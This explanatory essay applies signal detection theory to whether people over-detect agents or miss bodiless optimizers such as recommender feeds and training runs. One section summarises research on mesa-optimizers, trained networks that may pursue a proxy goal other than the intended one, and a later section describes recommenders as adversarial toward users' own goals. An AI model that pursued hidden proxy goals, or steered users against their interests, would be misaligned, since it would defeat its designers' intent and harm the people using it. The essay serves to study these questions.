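# Hyperactive Agency Detection and Whether People Miss Abstract Optimizers

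## Detecting agents, and what an abstract optimizer is

Agency detection is the judgement, often automatic, that an agent is present or caused an event. Minimally defined, an agent is something that acts to bring about particular outcomes, such as a leopard stalking a goat or a neighbour closing a gate. Whether agency requires more than that is disputed. The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie proposed in 1980 that people detect agents too readily and that religion arises from this tendency. The psychologist Justin Barrett later named the supposed mechanism the hyperactive (or hypersensitive) agency detection device (Andersen, 2017, *Predictive coding in agency detection*). The usual examples of agents are animals, people, or spirits that behave like people, but some of what steers daily life has no body. A recommender system is software that selects what a user sees next, often to raise a measure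 such as time spent. A training run is the repeated adjustment of a model's parameters to improve its score on an objective. People might see too many agents in such systems, as they supposedly do in the woods, or they might overlook them.

The standard example of agency detection is a rustle in the grass, which Scientific American's *Why People Believe Invisible Agents Control the World* says could be a dangerous predator or just the wind. *The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device* (Maij, van Schie and van Elk, 2019) uses a branch breaking in a dark forest. In both examples, the noise comes from an animal or the wind, and the listener attributes it to one or the other, so there are four possible outcomes. If an animal made the noise, attributing it to an animal is a hit, and attributing it to the wind is a miss, also called a false negative. If the wind made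 the noise, attributing it to an animal is a false alarm, or false positive, and attributing it to the wind is a correct rejection.

These names come from signal detection theory, a general account of decisions under uncertainty. NYU's lecture notes *Signal Detection Theory* illustrate the same four outcomes with a radiologist searching a scan for a tumour.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose every rustle gives the listener some amount of evidence for an animal, on a single scale. Wind noises cluster around a low value and animal noises around a higher one, but the two clusters overlap, so some gusts sound more like an animal than some animals do. The listener has to pick a cut-off and say "agent" whenever the evidence exceeds it. Two quantities then describe the performance. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two clusters, in standard deviations. The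 criterion, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the neutral point where the two curves cross. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on the bell curve below which that proportion of the curve lies, measured in standard deviations from the average. Half the curve lies below the average, so z(50%) is 0. About 89% lies below a point 1.25 standard deviations above the average, so z(89%) is about 1.25, and z(40%) is about −0.25.

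Take a listener who says "animal" at 89% of the rustles that animals cause and at 40% of those that the wind causes. Sensitivity is 1.25 − (−0.25) = 1.5. The criterion is −½(1.25 − 0.25) = −0.5. A criterion below zero is lenient, which means that the listener says "agent" on less evidence than a neutral observer would need. Above zero it is strict. The formulas also give the rates for other listeners:

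| Listener | d′ | c | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1.5 | −0.5 | 89% | 40% |
| Neutral | 1.5 | 0 | 77% | 23% |
| Strict | 1.5 | +0.5 | 60% | 11% |
| Neutral, with poor hearing | 0.5 | 0 | 60% | 40% |

The lenient listener is less accurate overall, making about 51 mistakes over 100 animal rustles and 100 wind rustles, compared with about 45 for the neutral listener. Leniency leads to 12 fewer misses but about 17 more false alarms. This trade-off is worthwhile if a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. Error management theory holds that natural selection favored many such trade-offs, and Fox (2024) traces the theory back to signal detection theory in *Error management theory and the ability to bias belief and doubt*.

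The listener in the bottom row of the table has no bias, yet raises as many false alarms as the lenient listener and misses as many animals as the strict one, because poor sensitivity produces both kinds of error. Many false alarms therefore do not show that people are biased toward seeing agents, nor do many misses show a bias against it.

Confusing the two can lead to the wrong remedy. Stanislaw and Todorov mention quality-control inspectors, who catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, usually because their criterion drifts. The remedies that work for this would fail if the inspectors were losing their ability to tell good items from bad. Biologists make the same distinction in other animals. *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* separates a reed warbler's readiness to evict an egg of a given colour from its ability to identify cuckoo eggs by colour,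 and treats only the readiness as bias.

When someone overlooks a recommender system, the reason is ambiguous in the same way. The person may demand too much evidence before suspecting that something is steering the feed, or nothing on the screen may distinguish a feed that steers from one that doesn't. Being more suspicious helps in the first case, but in the second it mostly leads the person to suspect feeds that don't steer.

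The arithmetic assumes that both clusters follow a bell curve and that the two curves have the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov regard the equal spread as particularly doubtful. Researchers cannot test it with plain yes-or-no answers; they need graded ratings of confidence. If the spreads differ, d′ changes when the criterion changes, so the two are no longer cleanly separated.

Maij and colleagues applied these measures to agency detection. In their first experiments, volunteers watched two-second clips of moving dots. In half the clips, 12 dots marked the joints of a walking person; in the other half, the experimenters scrambled those dots. They added between 48 and 192 distracting dots, asked after each clip whether the viewer had perceived a human agent, and computed d′ and c from the answers. The method works because the experimenters know which clips contain the walker. To study optimizer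 detection in the same way, experimenters need to know which cases contain an optimizer.

### What makes something an optimizer

An optimizer, in the broad sense, is a process or system that reliably moves toward states scoring higher on some measure. A very small one needs only a single number, w, and a measure of error, (w − 3)², with a lower error counting as a better score. Gradient descent, the basic method of training in machine learning, repeatedly shifts w a little in the direction that lowers the error. The slope of the error at any point is 2(w − 3). With a step size of 0.25 the rule is:

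new w = w − 0.25 × 2(w − 3)

Each step therefore halves the remaining distance to 3. Starting from 0, the values are 1.5, 2.25, 2.625. Starting from 10, they are 6.5, 4.75, 3.875, and after ten steps w is within 0.01 of 3. If somebody sets w to −400 partway through, the next steps close the gap from there.

That recovery is central to one influential definition. *The ground of optimization* describes an optimizing system as one that tends toward a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. The essay demonstrates this with a short program that finds the square root of two. If someone overwrites the program's running estimate while it works, it still reaches the same answer. Overwriting a central variable in most other software causes a crash or a wrong result.

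An objective written into the code does not by itself make a program an optimizer, because the step size also matters. If the step size is 1 and w starts at 0, w moves to 6, then back to 0, and alternates between them forever. The error measure and the slope formula are the same as before, but w never gets any closer to 3.

Nothing visibly moves during this process. The number w is stored in a computer's memory, and the procedure changes it by calculating a slope and subtracting. No part of the procedure represents a wish to reach 3 or what reaching it would be like. Training a large model applies the same basic idea to billions of numbers, using an error measured on data.

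Animate cues are the perceptible signs of a living thing, such as a body, a face, self-propelled motion or pursuit. Even very sparse cues can be enough for people to perceive an agent. Andersen cites experiments in which children and adults watched dots or geometric shapes move about a screen and took them for interacting agents with goals. An abstract optimizer, such as the training run, is an optimizer that has no body or motion that observers can perceive. An engineer may watch a line fall on a chart, but the line is only a record of the optimization.

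Many optimizers are not abstract. *The ground of optimization* counts a ball rolling into a valley as an optimizer, because the ball reaches the bottom from anywhere on the slopes and recovers from a nudge. It also counts a tree, which keeps growing upward after losing a piece of bark. The essay does not treat the tree as a goal-directed agent, and whether optimizing is enough to make something an agent is a separate dispute.

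A much narrower definition is common in AI safety research. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) reserves the word "optimizer" for a system that searches internally through possibilities for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. The paper's counterexample is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very reliably but doesn't search for anything, because its designer did the searching. This definition also excludes the ball, while gradient descent is an optimizer under both definitions.

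The broad definition is easier to use when studying what people notice, because onlookers see what a system does and seldom see how it works inside. However, it also counts a rolling ball as an optimizer, and people aren't overlooking much when they don't suspect an agent behind one.

### Three things that "the optimizer" can mean

Even with an agreed definition, "optimizer" is ambiguous in machine learning because it can refer to the training procedure, a trained model, or a deployed system.

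Engineers usually use "optimizer" to mean the training procedure. Gradient descent, which Hubinger and colleagues call the base optimizer, adjusts the model's parameters. Users rarely interact with it. Hubinger and colleagues point out that once training ends, the model's output no longer depends on the objective it was trained on. Someone who types a question into a finished model is therefore using a product of optimization, and the process that produced it may have ended months earlier.

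A trained model may or may not be an optimizer itself. Training pushes an image classifier toward low error, but the classifier, like the bottle cap, generally performs no search of its own. A network could, however, come to run a planning procedure that predicts the results of various plans and picks the one that scores best. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word they translate as "below". It searches for whatever happened to work in training. They imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it might go to either the doors or the red objects. In 2019 this was largely an argument about what could happen, although they could already cite networks designed to plan and others that had learned optimization algorithms.

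Mesa-optimizers are hard to detect because, on the narrow definition, whether a system optimizes depends on its internal structure. Someone could observe everything a model does and still be wrong about whether it is an optimizer.

The public meets optimizers in the form of deployed systems such as recommenders. A typical recommender predicts some measure of a user's response to each of many candidate items, such as minutes watched, and shows the items with the highest predictions. Whether the user watches or scrolls on becomes data for later training, which improves the predictions. Each selection involves a search, and the slower loop of training on many users' reactions can raise the measure over weeks.

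*The ground of optimization* recommends treating the thing that optimizes and the thing being optimized as one system. For a feed, that system would include the software, its users, and arguably the company that chose the metric. The essay also discusses how easily a system can be given a new target. A ball in a valley would need a different valley, whereas a robot carrying a vase needs only a small change in its memory to carry the vase somewhere else. A recommender is like the robot. If an engineer replaces clicks with minutes watched, the same software optimizes for a different result, though the page may look the same as before.

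So the same remark can be a hit or a false alarm depending on which optimizer it is about. Someone who says that a photo classifier is searching for the best answer is probably wrong about the classifier, though a search through possible parameters did produce it. Saying that a feed just shows the latest posts is right for a chronological feed but misses the optimizer in a ranked one, and the two can be hard to tell apart on a phone.

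*Hypersensitive Agency Detection*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of Personality and Individual Differences, defines the term as a tendency to attribute agency and intentionality where none exists or is likely to exist. Its opening example is people watching shapes move around a screen. A training run has no moving shapes to watch, and in a feed only the posts move. Does a bias toward seeing agents extend to systems like these?

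## The case that people see too many agents

This position goes back to Guthrie's 1980 theory of religion. In *Faces in the Clouds* (1993), Guthrie recalls that the theory grew out of his writing about a modern Japanese religious movement, which resembled other religions mainly in viewing the world as humanlike. He treats religion as systematic anthropomorphism, the attribution of human characteristics to nonhuman things or events, and explains anthropomorphism as a bet.

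Sights and sounds are ambiguous, so people must interpret them. The most valuable interpretations reveal whatever matters most to the observer, which is usually another person. Seeing a shadow in an alley as a person helps a lot if someone is there and does little harm if nobody is. People therefore try the human interpretation first and drop it if it fails. Guthrie explains animism, the attribution of life to inanimate things, in the same way, since a hiker is better off mistaking a boulder for a bear than the reverse. He thinks other animals do something similar, as when a cat takes a fluttering leaf for prey. He compares the strategy to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should try to believe in God, however unlikely God's existence seems, because the possible reward far exceeds the possible loss.

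Guthrie rejects two older explanations of anthropomorphism. One is that it comforts people, but much of it is frightening. The other is that people use their knowledge of themselves to explain things they understand less well, but he doubts that self-knowledge is any more reliable than other knowledge. He also holds that people anthropomorphize involuntarily, so knowing about the tendency does not prevent it. On the evening his publisher accepted his manuscript, he was walking under an umbrella in a downpour when water from a lawn sprinkler hit his legs sideways. He took it for rain and felt indignant that the weather was being unfair.

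In *Exploring the natural foundations of religion*, Barrett (2000) argued that ordinary cognition can support seemingly extraordinary religious ideas, and he counted what he then called the "agent" detection device as part of that cognition. Van Leeuwen and van Elk (2019), in *Seeking the Supernatural*, trace how the idea grew. Guthrie had written mainly about the illusory perception of humans, and Barrett broadened the idea to agents in general, meaning self-propelled, goal-directed creatures. In 2008 he and Lanman changed "agent" to "agency" so that the device would also pick up signs of beliefs, desires and intentions. A detector of self-propelled creatures would not be expected to respond to an abstract optimizer such as a training run, but a detector of intentions in general might.

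None of this yet explains belief in gods. Van Leeuwen and van Elk object that Guthrie never shows why people keep these experiences instead of discarding them like other illusions. A *Book Review* (2012) of Barrett's *Why Would Anyone Believe in God?* describes his answer, which combines the device with theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think and want. In the 2008 version, a curtain moves unexpectedly and someone senses a presence. Reasoning about minds then turns the presence into a dead grandfather who wishes to visit on the anniversary of his death. Barrett and Lanman claim only that such experiences, religious beliefs and talk about such beings reinforce one another, not that the experiences produce belief directly. A passing impression that a machine is an agent likewise differs from a belief that it is one. Guthrie mentions mechanics who see their tools as rebellious,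 but presumably few of them would defend that opinion if asked.

### When false alarms are worth having

Guthrie's bet can be stated exactly. Suppose a listener thinks that a rustle has probability p of coming from a predator. Fleeing then has probability 1 − p of being a false alarm, and staying has probability p of being a miss. The costs are measured against the right response: fleeing from a real predator also takes energy, so the cost of a miss is the harm beyond that. Fleeing is the cheaper policy on average when

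(1 − p) × C(false alarm) < p × C(miss)

which rearranges to

p > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]

If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 99, the threshold for fleeing is a 1% chance of a predator. Suppose predators cause 2% of rustles. Someone who flees every time is wrong 98% of the time and suffers 98 units of harm per 100 rustles, compared with 198 units for someone who ignores every rustle and is right 98% of the time.

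Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, used this kind of reasoning to explain how men and women misread each other's intentions. They proposed that psychological mechanisms are predictably biased wherever the costs of the two errors were unequal over evolutionary history. Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, extended the theory to many other biases and gave it a mathematical form that takes account of what the observer sees. Their example is an object in the grass that may be a snake or a stick. The likelihood ratio is the probability of its appearance if it is a snake, divided by the probability of the same appearance if it is a stick. The observer should act as if it is a snake when the ratio exceeds

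[p(stick) / p(snake)] × [C(false alarm) / C(miss)]

An unbiased observer would use a cut-off of 1, stepping back whenever an object looks more typical of a snake than of a stick. Haselton and Nettle assume nine sticks for every snake and a false alarm that does 1 unit of harm. If a miss does 50 units, the cut-off falls to 9 × 1/50 = 0.18, so the observer should step back even from an object that looks five times more typical of a stick. If a miss does 10 units, the formula gives 0.9, although the paper prints 0.82. If it does only 5, the cut-off is 1.8, so the observer should step back only from an object that looks at least 1.8 times more typical of a snake. Haselton and Nettle also say that when snakes are rare and not very dangerous, the best policy is biased against detecting them.

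The same bell curves show how large the bias can become. Suppose an observer with a sensitivity of 1.5 meets 10 snakes and 90 sticks, and missing a snake is 50 times as bad as mistaking a stick for one. The cut-off of 0.18 then corresponds to a criterion of about −1.14.

| Observer | Snakes missed | Sticks taken for snakes | All errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (c = 0) | 2.3 | 20.4 | 23 | 134 |
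| Lenient (c = −1.14) | 0.3 | 58.8 | 59 | 73 |
| Flees everything | 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The lenient observer makes more than twice as many errors as the neutral one, but those errors do little more than half as much harm in total. In *The evolution of error*, Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013) compare this to a smoke alarm, which manufacturers set to go off for burnt toast because missing a real fire is far worse.

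Haselton and Nettle apply the principle to agents, crediting Guthrie. They imagine someone who finds twigs in an improbably neat array. Wrongly suspecting that a person arranged them would make the observer a little more vigilant than necessary, while failing to suspect a real and hostile person could lead to serious harm. The example is unusual in this literature because the agent is absent, so the observer sees no moving animal or face, only the result of someone's activity.

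How much this supports the detection device depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is and how often agents are really present, and nobody has measured either. Haselton and Nettle call their nine-to-one ratio of sticks to snakes arbitrary, and the harms they assign to each mistake are also only illustrative. There are no figures at all for inferring unseen people from arrangements of twigs. The argument also requires that false alarms about agents do little harm, but a forager who leaves a good patch of food at every rustle loses meals. The derivation does answer the objection that evolution would have corrected so many mistakes. But it leaves open whether someone who reacts to a rustle really believes a predator is there. Haselton and Nettle count behaving as if something were true as adopting the belief, which other researchers dispute.

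The theory can also predict that people will miss a real intention, rather than see one that isn't there. Haselton and Buss predicted that women would underestimate men's commitment, because being deserted with a child did more harm than delaying a relationship. They found this underestimate in two studies, of 217 and 289 people.

### Faces, fingers and unreturned calls

The most familiar evidence for seeing too many agents is face pareidolia, which is seeing faces in clouds, toast and other objects. Even *Belief as explanation* (Willard and Russell-Wilks, 2025), which rejects the detection device, accepts that pareidolia is extremely well documented. But it points out that the brain corrects the illusion within about 250 milliseconds, and that a face alone does not persuade people that something is alive, since even small children know that a doll is not, however human it looks. Guthrie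 also says that people often dismiss the faces they see in clouds.

Pareidolia shows that people readily detect faces, but concluding that an agent is present takes a further step. Counting the faces people report in random patterns also can't establish whether they are biased, because false alarms can result from either a lenient criterion or poor sensitivity. Experimenters also need to include images that do contain faces and be careful about what the instructions lead people to expect.

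Research on the intentionality bias, the tendency to interpret ambiguous actions as deliberate, is more directly about agency. *(Un)intentionality bias in action observation revisited* (Tidoni, Merritt and colleagues, 2025) describes the two experiments used to argue for this bias. In 2008, Rosset gave people sentences describing actions and asked whether someone had done them on purpose or by accident. People under time pressure chose "on purpose" more often. Rosset concluded that people first assume behaviour is intentional, and need extra time and effort to recognize an accident.

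Moore and Pope tested the idea with video in 2014. Viewers saw a hand with one finger strapped to a key, which went down. The experimenters told them that either the person had pressed the key or a pulley underneath had pulled the finger. Although the pulley had done it, viewers judged the movement intentional more often than not. This tendency was stronger in people with more schizotypal traits, such as finding meaning in random events. However, the experiment used a single clip and only 24 trials. Viewers also answered aloud with no time limit, so the experiment could not test whether people think of the intentional answer first.

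Tidoni and colleagues tried to replicate the bias with more clips, more trials and quick key presses. They showed 42 people clips of two models whose fingers were attached to a button, and told them that a device sometimes pulled the finger down. In fact there was no working device, and an experimenter moved the button with a metal stick while the model moved in time with it. The researchers varied the delay before the movement from 0.1 to 2.5 seconds, expecting it to affect judgements, but it made no overall difference. Judgements depended on whether the finger was bent, as it normally is when someone presses a button. Viewers called bent-finger presses intentional 72% of the time in the first half of the session and 63% in the second, compared with 25% and 29% for straight-finger presses. The four figures average about 47%, so viewers did not generally lean toward seeing intention.

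Response times showed no sign of a default assumption of intent either. For a bent finger, people answered "intentional" faster than "unintentional" (0.62 seconds against 0.70). For a straight finger, they answered "unintentional" faster (0.59 against 0.72). If people always had to override an assumption of intent to recognize an accident, "unintentional" should have been slower in both cases. Tidoni and colleagues conclude that people compare the posture with the goal and judge intention from the fit. This analysis was not preregistered, and viewers could not answer until about a third of a second after the finger had stopped, so they might already have overridden a very fast default. The experiment also cannot supply a false-alarm rate, because the model and the experimenter moved together and neither answer was simply correct.

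People sometimes seem to read too much intention into events, at least when they have something to lose. Haselton and Nettle report work by Kramer, who asked business-school students what they would infer if a fellow student did not return an urgent call on the evening before an exam. First-year students were more likely than second-years to conclude that the other student did not want to speak to them, though the message might never have arrived. This fits error management theory, since newcomers have more to lose by overlooking hostility. But the calls were imaginary, so we can't tell which students were right.

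In the finger and telephone experiments, too, participants already know that a person is there. They judge whether that person meant something, not whether an agent exists. Someone could overestimate how often people act on purpose and still accurately tell which noises in a forest come from animals. Willard and Russell-Wilks say that direct tests of the detection device have produced no supporting evidence in almost 30 years. Without such evidence, the case rests on face illusions, judgements about human intentions and a plausible argument about which mistakes do more harm.

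### Machines as false alarms

Guthrie included machines from the start. *Faces in the Clouds* lists HAL, the fictional computer, alongside gods, gremlins and abominable snowmen among the humanlike beings that people find plausible to varying degrees. Van Leeuwen and van Elk note that he also discusses how people anthropomorphize their cars and computers. In a later restatement, *Religion as Anthropomorphism* (2016), Guthrie suggests that people's prototype of an intentional agent is their concept of the human mind. If so, someone who senses agency in a machine will tend to attribute other human traits to it, including feelings and perhaps resentment.

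Applied to AI, the argument is that people tend to see agents where there are none, and that software which talks or makes choices produces effects they normally associate with other people. On this view, the impression that the software is an agent is a false alarm, and a sensible user should ignore it.

The conclusion is stronger than the premises allow. A smoke alarm that often goes off for toast is still weak evidence of fire. In the snake example, the lenient observer says "snake" for 97% of snakes and 65% of sticks, so the report multiplies the odds of a snake by 0.97/0.65, or about 1.5. The neutral observer's report multiplies them by about 3.4. Bias weakens the evidence, but the report still slightly favours a snake as long as the observer says "snake" more often for real snakes than for sticks. Concluding that the impression of machine agency is false requires a further argument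 about what the machine does or how it works inside.

Whether people see too many agents also depends on what "agent" means. Suppose a user says a video feed "wants" to keep her watching. If the software selects videos to raise the minutes watched, she is right that something is steering toward that outcome, which may be enough for agency on the minimal definition. She is probably wrong if she means that the feed longs for her company. Guthrie's theory explains this second idea well, since it attributes a human characteristic to something nonhuman. Dismissing the whole remark as anthropomorphism would also reject the first idea, which is correct and which she may have good reason to act on.

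The lenient observer hardly ever misses a snake, so when that observer says "no snake", the odds of a snake fall about twelvefold. If people had an equally lenient detector for optimizers, their failure to suspect one in a feed would be good evidence that the feed contained none. That reasoning fails if the detector does not respond to software.

### Whether the theory reaches software

Error management theory predicts a bias only where one kind of error was repeatedly more harmful than the other over evolutionary history. Haselton and Nettle describe experiments that paired pictures with electric shocks. People overestimated how often the shocks accompanied pictures of snakes and spiders, but not pictures of flowers, mushrooms or damaged electrical outlets. Haselton and Nettle consider outlets much more dangerous than snakes in modern life, but outlets did not exist while natural selection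 was shaping human fears. From results like this, they infer that the mind has many separate mechanisms, each with a bias suited to its own subject, rather than a general tendency to be cautious about whatever is harmful.

Recommender systems and training runs are so new that none of our ancestors suffered for overlooking one, so the theory does not by itself predict that people will over-detect them. Overlooking an optimizer has become harmful today, which might be an excellent reason to be more suspicious, but natural selection has had no time to produce a bias in response.

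An old bias could still apply to new objects if they give the right cues. A program with a face or a human voice might trigger a mechanism that evolved to detect people, much as a rubber snake can frighten someone who has never seen a real one. This would explain why people over-detect agency in software that resembles a person, but not why they would do so in a plain ranked feed or a training run.

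The twigs suggest that people may have evolved to suspect an agent behind any improbable arrangement, in which case the agent would not need a body. Haselton and Nettle describe people as prone to see in random events "the operations of some unseen intelligence". Willard and Russell-Wilks observe that people readily attribute humanlike agency to the weather and to nature, which have none of an agent's physical characteristics. They attribute this to a deliberate search for explanations of important and puzzling events, such as droughts, rather than to a perceptual detector.

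On either account, the observer has to notice something that seems to need explaining. A neat row of twigs seems to need explaining because people know how fallen twigs usually lie. But few people know what their feed would look like if nothing were steering it, and a steady run of interesting videos gives them little reason to wonder.

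## The case that optimizers without bodies are missed

A feed can influence how someone spends an evening without showing any of the signs people associate with agents. In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Barnaby Crook argues that this creates a distinctive danger, because people who fail to recognise such systems as agents don't take the precautions they would take with an agent whose aims conflict with their own.

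Crook surveys how philosophers, biologists, psychologists, social scientists and AI researchers use the word "agent", and reduces the properties they mention to eight dimensions. A system can have more or less of each, and its scores make up its "agential profile". Crook doesn't try to settle whether AI systems really are agents. He scores a typical video recommender, a neural network that learns by trial and error to maximise watch time.

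| Dimension | Meaning | Recommender's score | Helps people recognise agents | Makes the recommender hard to deal with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Reliably brings about particular outcomes in varied conditions | High | Yes | Yes |
| Embodiment | Has a physical body in an environment | Very low | Yes | |
| Autonomy | Starts actions unprompted | Low to moderate | Yes | |
| Temporal coherence | Coordinates earlier and later actions | Low to moderate | Yes | |
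| Structural coherence | Has parts that work together | High | | Yes |
| Learning | Changes its behaviour with experience | Fairly high | | Yes |
| Flexibility | Adjusts its behaviour to the context | Moderate to high | | Yes |
| Reflexivity | Reflects on its own goals and reasons | Very low | | |

The scores are rough judgements. The recommender scores lower on autonomy because it acts only when a user prompts it. It also scores lower on temporal coherence because it has no lasting memory, although it can plan a sequence of recommendations. It scores higher on flexibility because it chooses from an enormous, changing catalogue and tailors the choice to each user.

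The last column concerns what Crook calls negotiating an agent, which means continuing to achieve one's own goals while interacting with it. In his example, a runner meets a growling stray dog and slows down or changes route. The dog's body and autonomy make it harder to deal with as well as easier to notice, so Crook claims only that the properties that make an agent hard to deal with are partly separate from those that make it noticeable. A recommender system has several of the properties that make an agent effective and few of those that would put a user on guard.

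### Goal-directedness is on both lists

Crook says modern AI systems do not score highly on the dimensions by which people recognise agents, but he gives his own recommender a high score on one of them, goal-directedness. Users should therefore have at least one good clue that it is an agent.

His answer is that people generally need some combination of these properties before they recognise an agent. A better answer may be that goal-directedness helps only an observer who can see it. Fields (2014), in *Motion, identity and the bias toward agency*, reviews an experiment that shows one way observers can detect it. Infants of six and a half months watched a featureless block move to a target. Some had previously seen it take one route around an obstacle, and others had seen it take two equally efficient routes. When the block later made an unnecessary detour, only the infants who had seen both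 routes looked longer, which suggests that seeing it reach the same place in different ways had led them to expect it to head efficiently for the target.

A recommender also reaches the same outcome by many routes. It shows comedy to one user and football to another, and both keep watching. But neither user sees the other's feed, and the total minutes watched usually aren't on the screen. The only part of the outcome a user observes is her own viewing, which she can easily explain by her interest in the videos.

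The overlap weakens Crook's explanation more than his conclusion. Users may well fail to recognise the recommender as an agent, but more because they can't see what it is steering toward than because it has no body. If so, showing people many users' feeds alongside their watch times should make them suspect an agent, even though the software has no body.

### Spaces that people don't watch

Fields traces the bias toward agency to a problem every infant faces. If a toy is on the rug at night and on a shelf in the morning, the infant has to suppose that something moved it in order to treat it as the same toy. Infants understand pushes and collisions they can see, but the only hidden cause they can represent is an agent, so they infer that someone moved the toy. Fields proposes that the brain constructs such a history, usually unconsciously, whenever it re-identifies an object after more than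 a few seconds.

Children learn about hidden mechanisms later. Three-year-olds know that some toys need batteries, four-year-olds understand that a wire can carry an effect from one object to another, and children grasp remote controls between four and five. Fields argues that they understand these mechanisms by analogy with the actions of agents. The analogy takes extra mental work, so an agent remains the default explanation even for adults.

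He also holds that people can identify an agent by its path of motion, whatever it looks like. He suggests this is because most self-propelled things our ancestors met were people or other animals. One could easily infer that people overlook agents that don't move.

The rest of the theory, however, suggests that people would detect optimizers without bodies. If people attribute hidden changes to an unknown "someone", they should do so whenever an app opens with different posts. They may instead be crediting the people who made the content. Friends wrote the posts and strangers made the videos, so a user can explain what is on the screen without considering the software that selected it. Her agency detection would then be working normally but identifying the wrong agents. An experimenter who asked only whether an agent was behind the feed might count her "yes" as detecting the software when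 she was thinking of whoever uploaded the video.

In *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition*, Fields and Levin (2022) make the much broader claim that people are "poor at recognizing intelligence in novel guises", which Crook quotes at the head of his paper. They define intelligence as competence in navigating a space, which can be physical space or any other collection of states with some notion of distance between them.

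Fields and Levin's most striking case is a flatworm in a solution of barium, which blocks channels that its nerve cells depend on. The worm's head degenerates, and the remaining tail grows a new head that barium doesn't harm. The new head differs from the old one in the activity of only a handful of genes. Flatworms don't encounter barium in the wild, and the cells don't have time to try every combination of genes. Fields and Levin describe the cells as finding their way through a space of possible patterns of gene activity.

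They attribute people's poor recognition of agents to the limits of the senses. If we could feel our blood chemistry in detail, they argue, we would readily recognise the pancreas, liver and kidneys as agents. *Bioelectric networks* likewise says that people are good at recognising intelligence only in medium-sized objects moving at medium speeds.

In these terms, gradient descent was navigating a space with one dimension when it brought the number w to 3, and a large training run navigates one with billions. Gradient descent may not navigate very intelligently. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* judges a system partly by whether it can leave a good position to reach a better one, as a dog does when it walks away from its goal to get around a fence. Plain gradient descent would get stuck at the first good position it reached. *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error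 minimization* (Hartl, Pio-Lopez and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to current AI. One of its examples is the diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until an image appears. The paper describes each step as a correction that moves the model through a space of possible images.

Crook adopts the remark about novel guises but not the whole theory. He denies that a recommender navigates a structured spatial environment, which is one reason he scores it so low on embodiment. Fields and Levin think a system can be embodied in a space other than the physical one, and that people miss such a system because they can't perceive the space it acts in. This explanation fits the feed better than Crook's, since users can't see the quantity the feed is raising.

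The flatworm shows that cells can solve an unfamiliar problem, but not how well people detect problem-solving. Fields and Levin themselves treat statements about a system's goals as hypotheses, to be judged by how well they help predict and control the system. By that standard, a biologist who declines to call a liver intelligent, but can predict its behavior equally well from its chemistry, may not have missed anything.

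### What systematic misses require

Suppose that nothing a user perceives distinguishes software that optimizes from software that doesn't. Her sensitivity, d′, is then zero. It may seem to follow that she will miss most optimizers, but that depends on her criterion. If she keeps the lenient criterion of −0.5 from the earlier example, the formulas give:

hit rate = false-alarm rate, because d′ = 0

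c = −z(rate) = −0.5, so z(rate) = 0.5 and the rate is about 69%

An observer who is biased toward seeing agents, but cannot tell optimizers from other software, would see agents in about 69% of all software, including pocket calculators and chronological feeds. She would miss 31% of optimizers, whereas an observer who also couldn't tell them apart but had no bias would miss half. If people evolved this bias and are poor at telling optimizers from other software, they would be suspicious of software in general.

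Systematic misses therefore need another explanation. People might apply a stricter criterion to software, perhaps because they think of it as a tool. Or they might make no judgement at all, because nothing prompts them to ask whether an agent is there. This could happen even if they are very sensitive to signs of agency that the software doesn't show.

| Observer | d′ | c | Says "agent" when software optimizes | Says "agent" when it doesn't |
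|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0 | −0.5 | 69% | 69% |
| Neutral | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Strict | 0 | +1.28 | 10% | 10% |
| Strict, but able to tell the difference | 1.5 | +2.03 | 10% | 0.3% |
| Lenient, but considers only one case in ten | 0 | −0.5 | 7% | 7% |

The observer in the bottom row would look strict to a researcher who counted only her spontaneous remarks, with a criterion of about +1.48, but she is lenient whenever the question occurs to her. Asking about every program would distinguish her from a strict observer, because her rate would rise from 7% to 69% while the strict observer's would stay at 10%. She would have as many false alarms as hits if the sample contained equal numbers of each kind of software. The question might also make people suspicious, which is another reason to include plenty of software that doesn't optimize.

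Crook's account fits the bottom row best. He treats recognising agents as an automatic response to certain cues, so software without those cues doesn't trigger it. If so, people can over-detect agents in the woods and still miss them in software, because the same lenient detector gets cues in the woods but none from the software. He adds that the detector need not be innate, since people could learn to recognise agents as they grow up and still rely on the same cues.

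### The four conditions

Overlooking an optimizer can be harmless. Crook is concerned with adversarial systems. System A is adversarial toward person B if A behaves as if maximising a measure whose value depends on B acting against B's higher-order goals. Higher-order goals are those people choose on reflection and pursue over time, such as health or a career. An action goes against a goal if it makes success less likely than a reasonable alternative would. A system can be adversarial even if nobody intends the conflict and the system doesn't represent B's goals.

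Crook then gives four conditions under which a system's profile, including its lack of recognisable cues, helps to explain a harm:

1. The person suffers harm as a result of acting against their higher-order goals while interacting with the system.
2. The system is adversarial toward that person.
3. Without the system's agent-like properties, the harm would not have occurred or would have been less severe.
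4. If the person had recognised the system as an agent, the harm would not have occurred or would have been less severe.

He applies them to compulsive use of platforms that rely on recommenders. For the first condition, he cites research in which many users report spending more time on such platforms than they would like. Heavy use also correlates with poorer mental health, although the correlation doesn't show which causes the other.

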